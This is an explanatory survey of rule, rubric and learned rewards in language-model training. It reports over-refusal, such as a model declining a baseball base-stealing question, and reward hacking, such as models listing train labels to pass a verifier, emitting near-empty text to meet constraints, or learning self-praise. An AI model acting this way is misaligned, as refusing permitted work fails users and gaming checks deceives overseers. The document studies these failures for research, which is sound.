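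In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced specific rules with 16 broad principles, and human judges of harmlessness with a language model. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For each pair of answers to a harmful request, the model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The researchers trained a single reward model on about 183,000 of these choices and 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot more harmless than one trained on human labels for both qualities.

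The test favoured the principles, though, because the chatbot trained on human labels was judged by a different standard from the one it had learned. Raters who supplied the older harmlessness labels had been free to reward evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", and the chatbot trained on their labels gave many of them. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer an answer that explains its objection over an equally harmless evasion.

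How specific the principles are seems to matter more for control than for overall harmlessness. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that the largest models could become harmless assistants from a single general principle, but that detailed lists still gave finer control over particular harms.

Mu and colleagues wanted to control which requests a chatbot refuses and in what tone, because a commercial policy specifies both, while the instruction "choose the less harmful response" leaves them to the judge. They combined Sparrow's use of specific rules with Constitutional AI's use of an AI judge. Both earlier projects had trained a reward model on the judgements, but Mu and colleagues added the AI judge's verdicts directly to the reward because a reward model might lose some of the detail.

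### How the rules become a reward

The policy covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and sorts requests by the response they call for. A request for criminal advice should get a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. Someone who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a "soft refusal" that offers sympathy and encourages them to seek help. The chatbot should comply fully with legitimate requests on the same subjects, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

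The rules use 21 propositions about an answer, among them "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply", "is judgmental" and "contains disallowed content". For each type of response, they define which combinations of propositions are ideal, flawed or unacceptable. A language model, the grader, receives the request, the answer and a description of one proposition, and outputs yes or no. The probability it assigns to "yes" is recorded as φ, a number between 0 and 1. The program also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the answer is to belong to each of five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed", and adds these estimates to the set of numbers. A hard refusal has 20 numbers in all.

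The reward adds them, with weights, to the score of a reward model trained only on human judgements of helpfulness:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

To choose the weights, software takes pairs of answers in which the rules rank answer a above answer b, and minimises the average of

max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a))

This is a hinge loss, the kind that the automaton-based method *RLAF* uses, with a margin of 1.

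Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb. The helpfulness model has never seen such a request in training and scores the instructions highest. With a weight of 1 for refusing, −2 for being judgmental and −3 for disallowed content, three possible answers come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
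| Short apology and refusal | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Instructions | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.97 | −1.49 |

Helpfulness alone ranks the answers in reverse order, giving losses of 1.7, 2.3 and 1.6 for the three pairs. With the weights, each answer scores more than 1 above the next, so every loss is zero. In the real experiment, the model trained only for helpfulness declined a request for bomb-making instructions but added remarks about its role and people's safety, which the researchers classed as a judgmental refusal. The rule-trained model answered, "My apologies, but I cannot help with that request."

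The researchers fitted the weights without human rankings. Since the rules describe good and bad answers, a language model could write examples of both for each prompt, for instance one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The team did this for about 6,700 prompts, although around 300 per response type would have been enough. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. For the comparison model, annotators rated four answers to each of the same prompts on a scale from 1 to 7, producing about 27,000 ratings.

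### What the test found

Researchers from the team then judged answers from three models without knowing which model had written each one. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers judged that 283 of the prompts called for compliance and 70 for a hard refusal.

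| Training | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Helpfulness data and human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Helpfulness data and written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and the rule-trained model has the highest F1 because it does well on both. The human-label model never gave an unsafe answer, but it refused about one in seven legitimate requests. For example, it apologised and declined when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

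F1 weights safety and compliance equally, which a developer may not want. Even the model with no safety training scores higher on F1 than the one trained on human safety labels. The human-label model was 2.7 points safer than the rule-trained one but 12.3 points worse on over-refusal, so a developer who values a point of safety at more than 4.5 points of over-refusal would choose the human labels. The safety gap is also uncertain, since it amounts to at most ten answers on a test this size.

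A larger test on 790 unsafe WildChat prompts confirmed that the human-label model was safer, according to all three automated judges. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from another company, passed 98.8% of the human-label model's answers and 95.2% of the rule-trained model's, so the rule-trained model failed four times as often. On XSTest, the human-label model complied with 95.5% of requests and the rule-trained model with 99.5%, a much smaller gap than in the human evaluation. Most of the human-label model's over-refusals therefore probably came from WildChat requests that an automated filter had flagged as unsafe but the researchers judged legitimate.

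### How fair the comparison was

The human-label model in the table was the second attempt, after the first refused every legitimate request in the evaluation. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but in them annotators had ranked refusals high three times as often as low, because they had seldom included a refusal among the bad answers to a legitimate request. The reward model therefore had little evidence that refusing a legitimate request was wrong, and scored such refusals almost as high as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one poor answer to each legitimate request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again.

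The repaired data may still have been unbalanced, so the 12-point difference in over-refusal may reflect this dataset as well as the method. But the episode also favours rules, because a faulty rule can be found and rewritten before training, whereas the gap in the human data was found only after a full training run. Vague instructions also led some annotators to prefer answers to people at risk of self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country.

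Training with written rules still requires some balance between dangerous and legitimate prompts. When the researchers changed the proportion of the two, the rule-trained model also became either safer and more prone to refuse, or less safe and less prone to refuse.

The automated evaluation also favoured the rule-trained model because it used the same propositions and the same kind of grader as the training, so a model that had learned to satisfy a mistaken grader would still have scored well. There is little sign that this happened, since the rule-trained model's lead in F1 was larger in the human evaluation (5.4 points) than in the automated one (3.3 points), although the two used different prompts. The human judges belonged to the team that wrote the rules, so their verdicts measure how well each model followed that team's policy, not whether users would agree with it.

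The method depends on a capable grader. Average accuracy on the labelled answers was 44% for the smallest model, which is worse than guessing, and rose with model size to 68%, 75% and 94%. The largest model was comparable in size to GPT-4. The 94% may be slightly optimistic because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on answers from the same set. Policies trained with weaker graders stayed about as safe but refused more legitimate requests.

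In a test with smaller models, the automated F1 was 94.1% with the rules, 85.7% with all the human labels and 81.5% with human labels for only 518 answers. The last comparison is rough because different annotators labelled the smaller set. Adding the rules to the reward model that had learned from human safety labels raised F1 from 85.7% to 93.9%, which shows that rules can correct a learned reward without replacing it.

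### Rules extracted from preferences

Writing rules takes expertise, but rules can also be extracted from preference data, which already contain people's standards implicitly. *AUTORULE* (Wang and Xiong, 2025) gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, 256 pairs of answers with the preferred one marked and had it reason about why that answer was better. The model then extracted explicit rules from each chain of reasoning and merged duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original list. One of the remaining rules is that the chatbot should seek clarification when a request is ambiguous. During training, a smaller language model checks each answer against the rules, and the share of rules the answer satisfies is scaled and added to the score from a learned reward model.

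Wang and Xiong tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges a chatbot's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for length, the judge preferred the answers of the model trained with rules in 21.6% of comparisons. Four versions trained with the same learned reward model but no rules scored between 15.1% and 16.8%.

Much of that gain came from telling the checker to pass an answer only if it was concise as well as satisfying the rule. Two versions that didn't require concise answers had corrected win rates of 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than without rules. The second had a higher uncorrected win rate than the full method (21.6% against 18.6%), so its answers may have won partly by being longer. The main experiment is therefore better evidence for rewarding short answers than for the extracted rules. It is also only indirect evidence about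 human judgement, because the preferences came from language models. With rules drawn from human preferences on a different benchmark, the average score rose from 7.68 to 7.85 out of 10.

### Rubrics and checklists since 2025

Sparrow and Rule Based Rewards apply the same rules to every conversation, whereas rubrics and checklists fit the criteria to each request. This suits a chatbot that may write a poem in one conversation and a contract in the next. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a system that wrote checklists of yes-or-no questions for 130,000 real instructions. A large language model graded each answer on each question, helped by a program when the question could be checked exactly, such as how often a letter appears. The weighted scores determined which of two answers was better, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from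 these choices through DPO.

The comparison used the same prompts and the same training method with other judges, including two published reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Results on two benchmarks were as follows:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval: all format instructions met, strictly scored | InFoBench: requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.5% | 78.1% |
| Skywork | 68.0% | 82.0% |
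| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 83.5% |
| Same AI judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 76.1% |
| Checklists | 72.6% | 84.1% |

Without its checklist the same judge made the model worse on both tests, so the gain came from the checklist questions and not just from a stronger judge. On IFEval, the checklists did little more than prevent a loss under strict scoring, though the model improved from 75.0% to 77.3% under looser scoring. The checklists beat ArmoRM by less than a point on InFoBench, and Skywork beat them by a large margin on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation. Checklists were the only source of feedback that helped on all five benchmarks in the study, which is a weaker result than the paper's title suggests. Skywork and ArmoRM were also trained on other people's data for general use, so a reward model trained for these instructions might have done better.

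Other experiments compare rubrics with weaker or different alternatives. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) reports that, in medicine and science, training on rubrics clearly beat training on a language model's single overall rating. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), adding 5,000 answers from other models to the training data of a Bradley-Terry reward model did not improve its guidance, whereas a rubric could capture general principles from few examples. The paper notes that other teams had succeeded with such answers by using up to 20 million samples.

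How much a rubric helps depends on how complete it is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also puts Paris in Asia would get full marks. In their system, one language model writes bad answers that pass the current rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch them. On nine sets of answer pairs, this raised the rubrics' average accuracy at picking the better answer from 70.1% to 77.1%. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with the unrevised rubrics raised its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 18.2%, while training it with the revised ones raised it to 24.3%. The experiment did not include a learned reward model, but the gap between the two rubric rewards was larger than many reported gaps between rubrics and reward models.

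### The same biased labels for both

In most of these tests, rules and reward models get their information from different sources. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by fitting both to the same labels. Their reward is a weighted sum, like that of Mu and colleagues, but on a much larger scale. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and used the 89 that varied enough in their experiments.

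In one experiment, the model had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers altered the preference labels so that they increasingly favoured the stereotypical choice. As the bias grew, models trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotypical recommendations, for films as well as jobs. Models trained with the rubric reward changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently because of their sex but none for which sex benefits, so the fitted weights had almost no way to express the bias. This limit helped here because the preference was unwanted, but it would also keep the reward from learning a legitimate preference that nobody had written down.

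Explicit weights also make faults easier to find. When Gaebler and colleagues fitted the rubric to rankings by the language model Gemma, sycophancy received a positive weight, although the constitution that guided the rankings discourages it. The researchers could see this and make the weight negative. As they increased the penalty, the trained model's ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. They trained the model by choosing the best answers from a fixed collection, so the results do not show how well such a reward works when a policy can search for new ways to score highly.

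### In what sense these systems are neurosymbolic

Rule Based Rewards comes closest to being neurosymbolic in the strict sense. It has propositions, rules that combine them into classes, and a grader that acts as a labelling function. If the grader's outputs were certain and correct, anyone could work out a response's class by hand. But the grader is a neural network that returns probabilities, and multiplying them treats its errors as independent, which they may not be. The weighted sum also lets one feature offset another, so a response with forbidden content can still win if its helpfulness score is high enough, whereas a shield would block it. The rules describe only single responses, with no automaton to track a conversation.

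The other systems are neurosymbolic only in the broad sense. Sparrow's rules are written in prose, which people interpret and a network learns to apply. Constitutional AI uses its principles to train a reward model, in which nobody can look up or edit the effect of a single principle. A checklist combines exact checks, such as a program that counts commas, with inexact ones, such as a language model that judges tone.

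### Behaviour that resists propositions

Refusals suit this approach because a reader can tell from one answer whether it apologises, declines or lectures. Even for refusals, the largest grader's accuracy ranged from almost 100% on threatening language down to 83% on whether an answer was complete and correct, which requires knowledge of the subject.

Some faults cannot be detected from a single answer. Praise for a user's poem may be sincere or sycophantic, and a cautious job recommendation may reflect the applicant's qualifications or sex. To check for such faults, Gaebler and colleagues remove the user's opinion or the demographic details from the prompt, generate new answers and have the grader check whether the substance changes. This method can test only the influences that someone has thought to vary.

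Other faults appear only across many answers. Sparrow could obey its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still seldom mention women when users ask about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues measured bias with sentences that test whom a pronoun refers to, scoring it from 0 for an even balance to 1 for always choosing the stereotype. The score rose from 0.06 before reinforcement learning to 0.10 afterwards, while Sparrow got better at following its rules.

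Quality in writing is hard to divide up for a different reason, which is that it depends on how the parts work together. An essay can have a clear thesis, relevant evidence and no slang, and still be dull or badly argued. Mu and colleagues expect rules for such tasks to be difficult to write. They suggest using a reward model trained on human judgements for overall coherence, and a rule for requirements such as a ban on slang.

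## Experiments on agents that exploit flaws in their reward

Reward hacking occurs when the training reward goes up while the model does no better at the intended task, or does worse. An experiment can detect this only with a second measure of success that isn't used in training. This measure can be an exact test for logic puzzles and computer programs, but for stories and medical advice it is usually a stronger language model, whose own biases affect the results.

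### Learned rewards

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained policies on smaller models that imitated it. As the policies' KL divergence from the initial policy grew, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the true reward, given by the large model, rose and then fell.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied judges of creative writing that give their verdicts in words. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on Reddit votes on stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained smaller judges on its verdicts, some of which answered "A" or "B" immediately while others reasoned first. A policy then wrote two new stories for each prompt, a small judge chose one, and the policy was trained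 on that choice with DPO.

At every size, judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the judge that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, enough to win about 67% of comparisons. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. One reasoning judge produced a better policy when it was 79% accurate than after further training raised its accuracy to 82%.

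The reference judge also answers at once, so it may share preferences with the small judges that do the same. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the eight pairings, it chose the answer-at-once version in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. A high rating could also hide repetition across stories, because a judge that sees one prompt at a time cannot detect it. In one pairing, 94% of the stories that the answer-at-once policy wrote at its peak opened with the same line.

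With a 4-billion-parameter policy, increasing the judge from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. In a separate set of runs, a stronger KL penalty lowered the peak, which was 357 with β = 0.1 and 1,122 with β = 0.002, the weakest penalty the researchers tried. Both KL results fit the pattern of rise and fall if the strongly penalised policies never got near the top of the curve and the weakly penalised ones had not yet passed it. More capable policies may pass the top sooner. Under the same reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and an 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130.

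### Exact rules

A checking program applies its test without error, but the test may cover less than the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave language models descriptions of trains and asked for a short logical rule that tells eastbound trains from westbound ones. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A correct answer is

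eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red)

which means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and that car is red. The verifier runs the answer on the example trains and accepts it if every label comes out right. But an answer that just lists the labels, "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", gets every label right too, and it contains no rule.

To catch such lists, Helff and colleagues run the same answer again after renaming the trains and cars. If train0 becomes t1, the rule about red cars still works because the colours have not changed, but the list, which names train0, fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails after the renaming.

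They gave 1,000 such puzzles to GPT-5 mini at three levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | 0 |
| Medium | 68% | 32 |
| High | 80% | 84 |

More effort produced more real solutions but also more shortcuts. At high effort, about 70% of the shortcuts came from the hardest quarter of the puzzles, so the model seems to fall back on listing when it cannot find the rule. The full-size GPT-5 took only four shortcuts, while the smallest version, GPT-5 nano, took 368. Some lists looked like rules, such as a GPT-5 answer that a train goes east if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars, up to car10_1. A person skimming the answers could miss this, but the renaming test catches it.

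Models that had not been trained against verifiers took no shortcuts. That comparison is weak evidence about the cause, because Helff and colleagues had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. They got stronger evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renames the objects first. With the original verifier, scores under the two checks began to separate around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment used a single run for each verifier and one kind of puzzle. Renaming also detects only reliance on names. An answer that described each eastbound train by its complete set of colours and lengths could pass both checks, though it would be hardly more general than a list.

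Exact checks can also reward answers that are nearly empty. Tests of instruction following often attach a requirement to a request, such as "include exactly five numbers", and have a program check it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered well, with a quality rating of 9.33 out of 10. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The program gave that answer full marks, and the language models that rated quality gave it 2.00.

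Training on such checks makes the problem worse. Across five model configurations, the share of constraints met rose from 27% to 45%, while average quality fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Quality fell by 1.3 points even on prompts where the model had met the constraints before training. This happened because the reward did not depend on whether the response answered the request, not because the program miscounted.

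### Rubrics

A rubric can fail because the language model applying it misjudges a criterion, because the criteria leave something out, or both. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted criteria. The weak verifier, GPT-4o mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% in both fields.

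To find the verifiers' errors, the panel graded the trained model's answers with the same rubrics every 25 training steps. The researchers looked only at criteria for which the model had newly received credit, and counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak verifier, the share of wrong credits rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

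The most common error, a third of all cases, was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a drug and warn about its side effects, the verifier might give credit for the recommendation alone. The strong verifier made the same kinds of error in about the same proportions, but a seventh as often.

To find omissions in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. Errors in checking cannot easily explain this reversal, because the same panel judged both times.

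Without the rubric, the judges rated the trained model's answers 1.1 points more complete on a 7-point scale, but 0.9 points less accurate, 1.1 points less relevant and 2.9 points less concise. The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. A rubric's author can list the facts that a good answer mentions, but not every false or irrelevant statement that a bad one might add.

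Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the judges without a rubric were language models, which may not favour short answers to the same degree as patients. The better verifier cut the loss of overall quality in medicine from 2.3 points to 1.0. The model trained with it also kept improving on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. But 76% of HealthBench's weight also rewards content for being present, so the test partly shares the omission.

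Some flaws take a long time to show up. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a certain feature. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for a certain format and step 478 for answers that praised themselves, so a trial run of 400 steps would have missed the self-praise. The order matched how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, so the policy picked them up while it was learning the task, whereas self-praise was more common in failures. After the policy discovered self-praise, its final score on a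 separate test was 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without the planted bias.

### Random and systematic errors

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how much harm a faulty verifier does. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, reversed the verifier's verdicts at random and found little loss at error rates up to 15% (some later papers give the limit as 20%). Egashira and colleagues built consistent errors into arithmetic tasks, and their results ranged from slower learning to complete collapse.

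Suppose a verifier has an independent 15% chance of reversing each verdict. A correct answer then earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so the model still learns to answer correctly, but more slowly. Now suppose the verifier's only mistake is to accept one particular wrong answer every time. Its overall error rate may be far below 15%, but that answer always earns 1, the same as the correct one, and more training does not average the error out.

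Real test suites for programs make errors of this persistent kind. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how much harm these errors do, fixing the main hypotheses and thresholds in advance. One group of models trained on 250 programming tasks with the original tests, about three per task. Another trained on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests each. The original tests rewarded programs that failed the larger set often enough to raise the training reward by 8.4 points. But on new tasks, the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher, and the experiment ruled out a difference of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

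The models were not learning to exploit the weak tests. The share of reward that went to faulty programs did not grow during training, and untrained models already made the same characteristic mistakes on most of the tasks that Zhang checked. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger test set were wrong, and the others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the generated tests.

The result covers small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for only 400 steps. Both groups improved by less than 3 points over the untrained model, so they had little improvement to lose, and a loss of even 0.75 points would matter.

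*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines more precisely which errors do harm, using a task whose true reward a program can compute. A software gate allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target domain and the user's role, and the model has to explain the decision by naming the features behind it. The gate has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the program can work out exactly which features matter. It then scores the explanation for naming all of those features and no others.

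One of the faulty verifiers gives full marks whenever the named features are enough to determine the decision, and does not penalise superfluous ones. If three features decide the case and the explanation names eight, including those three, the verifier gives it 1. The true score is 0.55, because only three of the eight features belong there. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model with this verifier and several others, some of them in two separate runs:

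| Verifier used in training | True score after training (0.73 before) |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.84 and 0.91 |
| Works from a gate with one rule missing | 0.88 and 0.84 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.82 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.68 and 0.65 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.67 and 0.64 |

The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly. The training method compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average, so a wrong score does little harm if the ranking is right.

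Randomly misreading each feature 15% of the time did as much damage as ignoring superfluous features. With ten features, that error rate affects 80% of the explanations, far more than if the verifier reversed 15% of its final verdicts, so the result may still be consistent with the claim that training tolerates such noise. With random errors, the verifier's own score ended below the true score, so a developer watching the training would have seen that it was going badly. But the verifier that ignored superfluous features reported a score of 0.94 while the true score was falling.

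When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and settings, the overgenerous verifier again did harm in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the harm was at most 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment, and they could not explain the difference.

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest why consistent errors spread only sometimes. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. In some runs each problem had its own wrong answer, and in others all the problems shared one. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% with separate wrong answers and 16% with a shared one, though the 16% figure varied widely between runs. With a more common training algorithm, the shared wrong answer gained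 66 percentage points.

This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts "13" for 3 × 5 but for no other problem. Training on 3 × 5 makes "13" more likely, but "13" gets no reward on the other 63 problems, so training on them makes it less likely and can outweigh the effect of the one. If the verifier accepts "13" for every problem, none of the training makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems that shared a wrong answer no longer made a difference.

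This would fit the results on larger models. In Zhang's experiment, wrong programs that each pass the tests of one task did not spread. Listing the trains, which works on every puzzle, did spread. Li and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis because they tested it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

### What mitigations achieve

A KL penalty cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones that earn the same reward, because the best policy under the penalty keeps their relative probability the same as in the starting model. In the multiplication experiment, a strong penalty reduced accuracy from 98% to 82% because it stopped training from eliminating the isolated wrong answers. When Yoon and colleagues tried stronger penalties on one of their small models, the penalty that preserved answer quality also removed nearly all the benefit of training, and the share of constraints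 met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%.

Their own method uses the frozen starting model to measure how likely an answer would be if the prompt contained only the request, without the constraint. An answer such as "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is very unlikely as a reply to the request alone. An answer that meets at least one constraint earns a bonus if its likelihood lies between those of two answers from the starting model, one written with the constraint and one without. Across the five configurations, the method raised the share of constraints met from 27% to 35% and left average quality at 4.6. Ordinary training had reached 45%, but with much worse answers.

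An answer whose likelihood is above the upper limit earns nothing. The limit is necessary because models can exploit the likelihood bonus. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood, one model wrote long, repetitive text, and its quality fell from 4.0 to 1.9. They also tried bonuses from two language-model judges. With the stronger judge, answers met slightly fewer constraints than with their own method. Quality was slightly higher, but that judge had the same instructions as the quality test.

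In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions with the full rubric, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, but a stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28% to 30% in medicine and from 50% to 57% in science.

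The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, ten points above the late average with dropout, so stopping at the peak would have gained more than dropout did. The peak is hard to recognise because the training judge's score keeps rising after it and the stronger judge costs 20 times as much. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They measured how much less likely the policy's own rubric-guided answers became when they removed the rubric from the prompt. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

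Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that if a verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, its errors cannot be found without information from outside the training record. Two hypothetical worlds can have the same verifier, prompts, answers and rewards, even though everything the verifier accepts is correct in one world and some of it is wrong in the other. No analysis of the training record can tell these worlds apart, and no correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer wrong answers without also risking the correct ones.

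Moya and colleagues audit some of the accepted answers to find out which are correct, then adjust training to make the wrong ones less likely. They choose the adjustment so that it does not change how fast the total share of accepted answers grows. Any probability taken from the wrong accepted answers therefore goes to correct ones.

They tested this on a model that had to replace digits according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the others wrong. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. After training with an audit of a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% were correct. The task suited the method because a program could audit answers without error and every hack took the same form. An audit of medical advice would need experts, who sometimes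 disagree.

### Are rules safer than learned rewards?

These experiments give no reason to think that exact rules fail less often than rubrics or learned rewards. None of them trains the same policy on the same task with all three, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. But the exact checks used by Yoon and colleagues lowered answer quality in every configuration they tried. The failure rate also depends heavily on the model, with GPT-5 taking 4 shortcuts and GPT-5 nano taking 368.

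The case for rules is stronger in finding and repairing faults. Helff and colleagues removed the incentive to list trains by changing the verifier once, without collecting any new judgements. Developers can also find some faults before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured the share that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This share was a good predictor of where training would reward faulty programs (rank correlation 0.80). Arunkumar and colleagues measured beforehand how often each of their verifiers preferred the worse of two sample explanations. The overgenerous verifier did so 21% of the time, and the fix is to penalise superfluous features.

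A learned reward has no such line to correct. Raychev and colleagues could improve their reward by using a larger judge or an earlier version of the same judge, but they had only other language models with which to check whether the stories had improved.

Rules lose much of this advantage on open-ended tasks. If a verifier gives credit when only half of a criterion is met, a developer can split the criterion in two. But the medical rubrics of Mahmoud and colleagues also lacked penalties for faults that nobody had listed, and the researchers found this only by asking judges to ignore the rubric. To find such gaps, rubric developers depend on the same kind of overall judgement as reward model developers.

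## What is seen in systems in use

OpenAI, DeepSeek and the developers of the open model Olmo 3 each combined several kinds of reward to produce a good language model for release. A researcher who wants to compare two rewards instead trains two copies of one model and changes only the reward.

### Programs for reasoning, learned rewards for conversation

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called R1-Zero, whose reward came from rules alone. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the model had set out its reasoning and its answer in the required format. The quality of the reasoning did not affect the reward. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%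 during training.

DeepSeek wrote in its original report on the model that it had avoided neural reward models because they may be open to reward hacking in large-scale training. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT*, a journal article, adds that rules give clear and stable objectives in mathematics and coding but can miss style and conversational cues.

DeepSeek's training also relied less on the KL penalty than the standard method does. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the researchers periodically replaced the reference policy with the latest one, so the penalty limited only how far the model had moved since the last replacement. That would be risky with a learned reward, which becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on, but a program that compares answers with known solutions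 applies the same test however far the policy moves.

But the rules left out much of what users want. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the next model, R1, the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. In a last stage of reinforcement learning, they also used a reward model to make the answers more helpful and less harmful. Scores before and after that stage show where it made a difference:

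| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (format instructions) | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (conversation) | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
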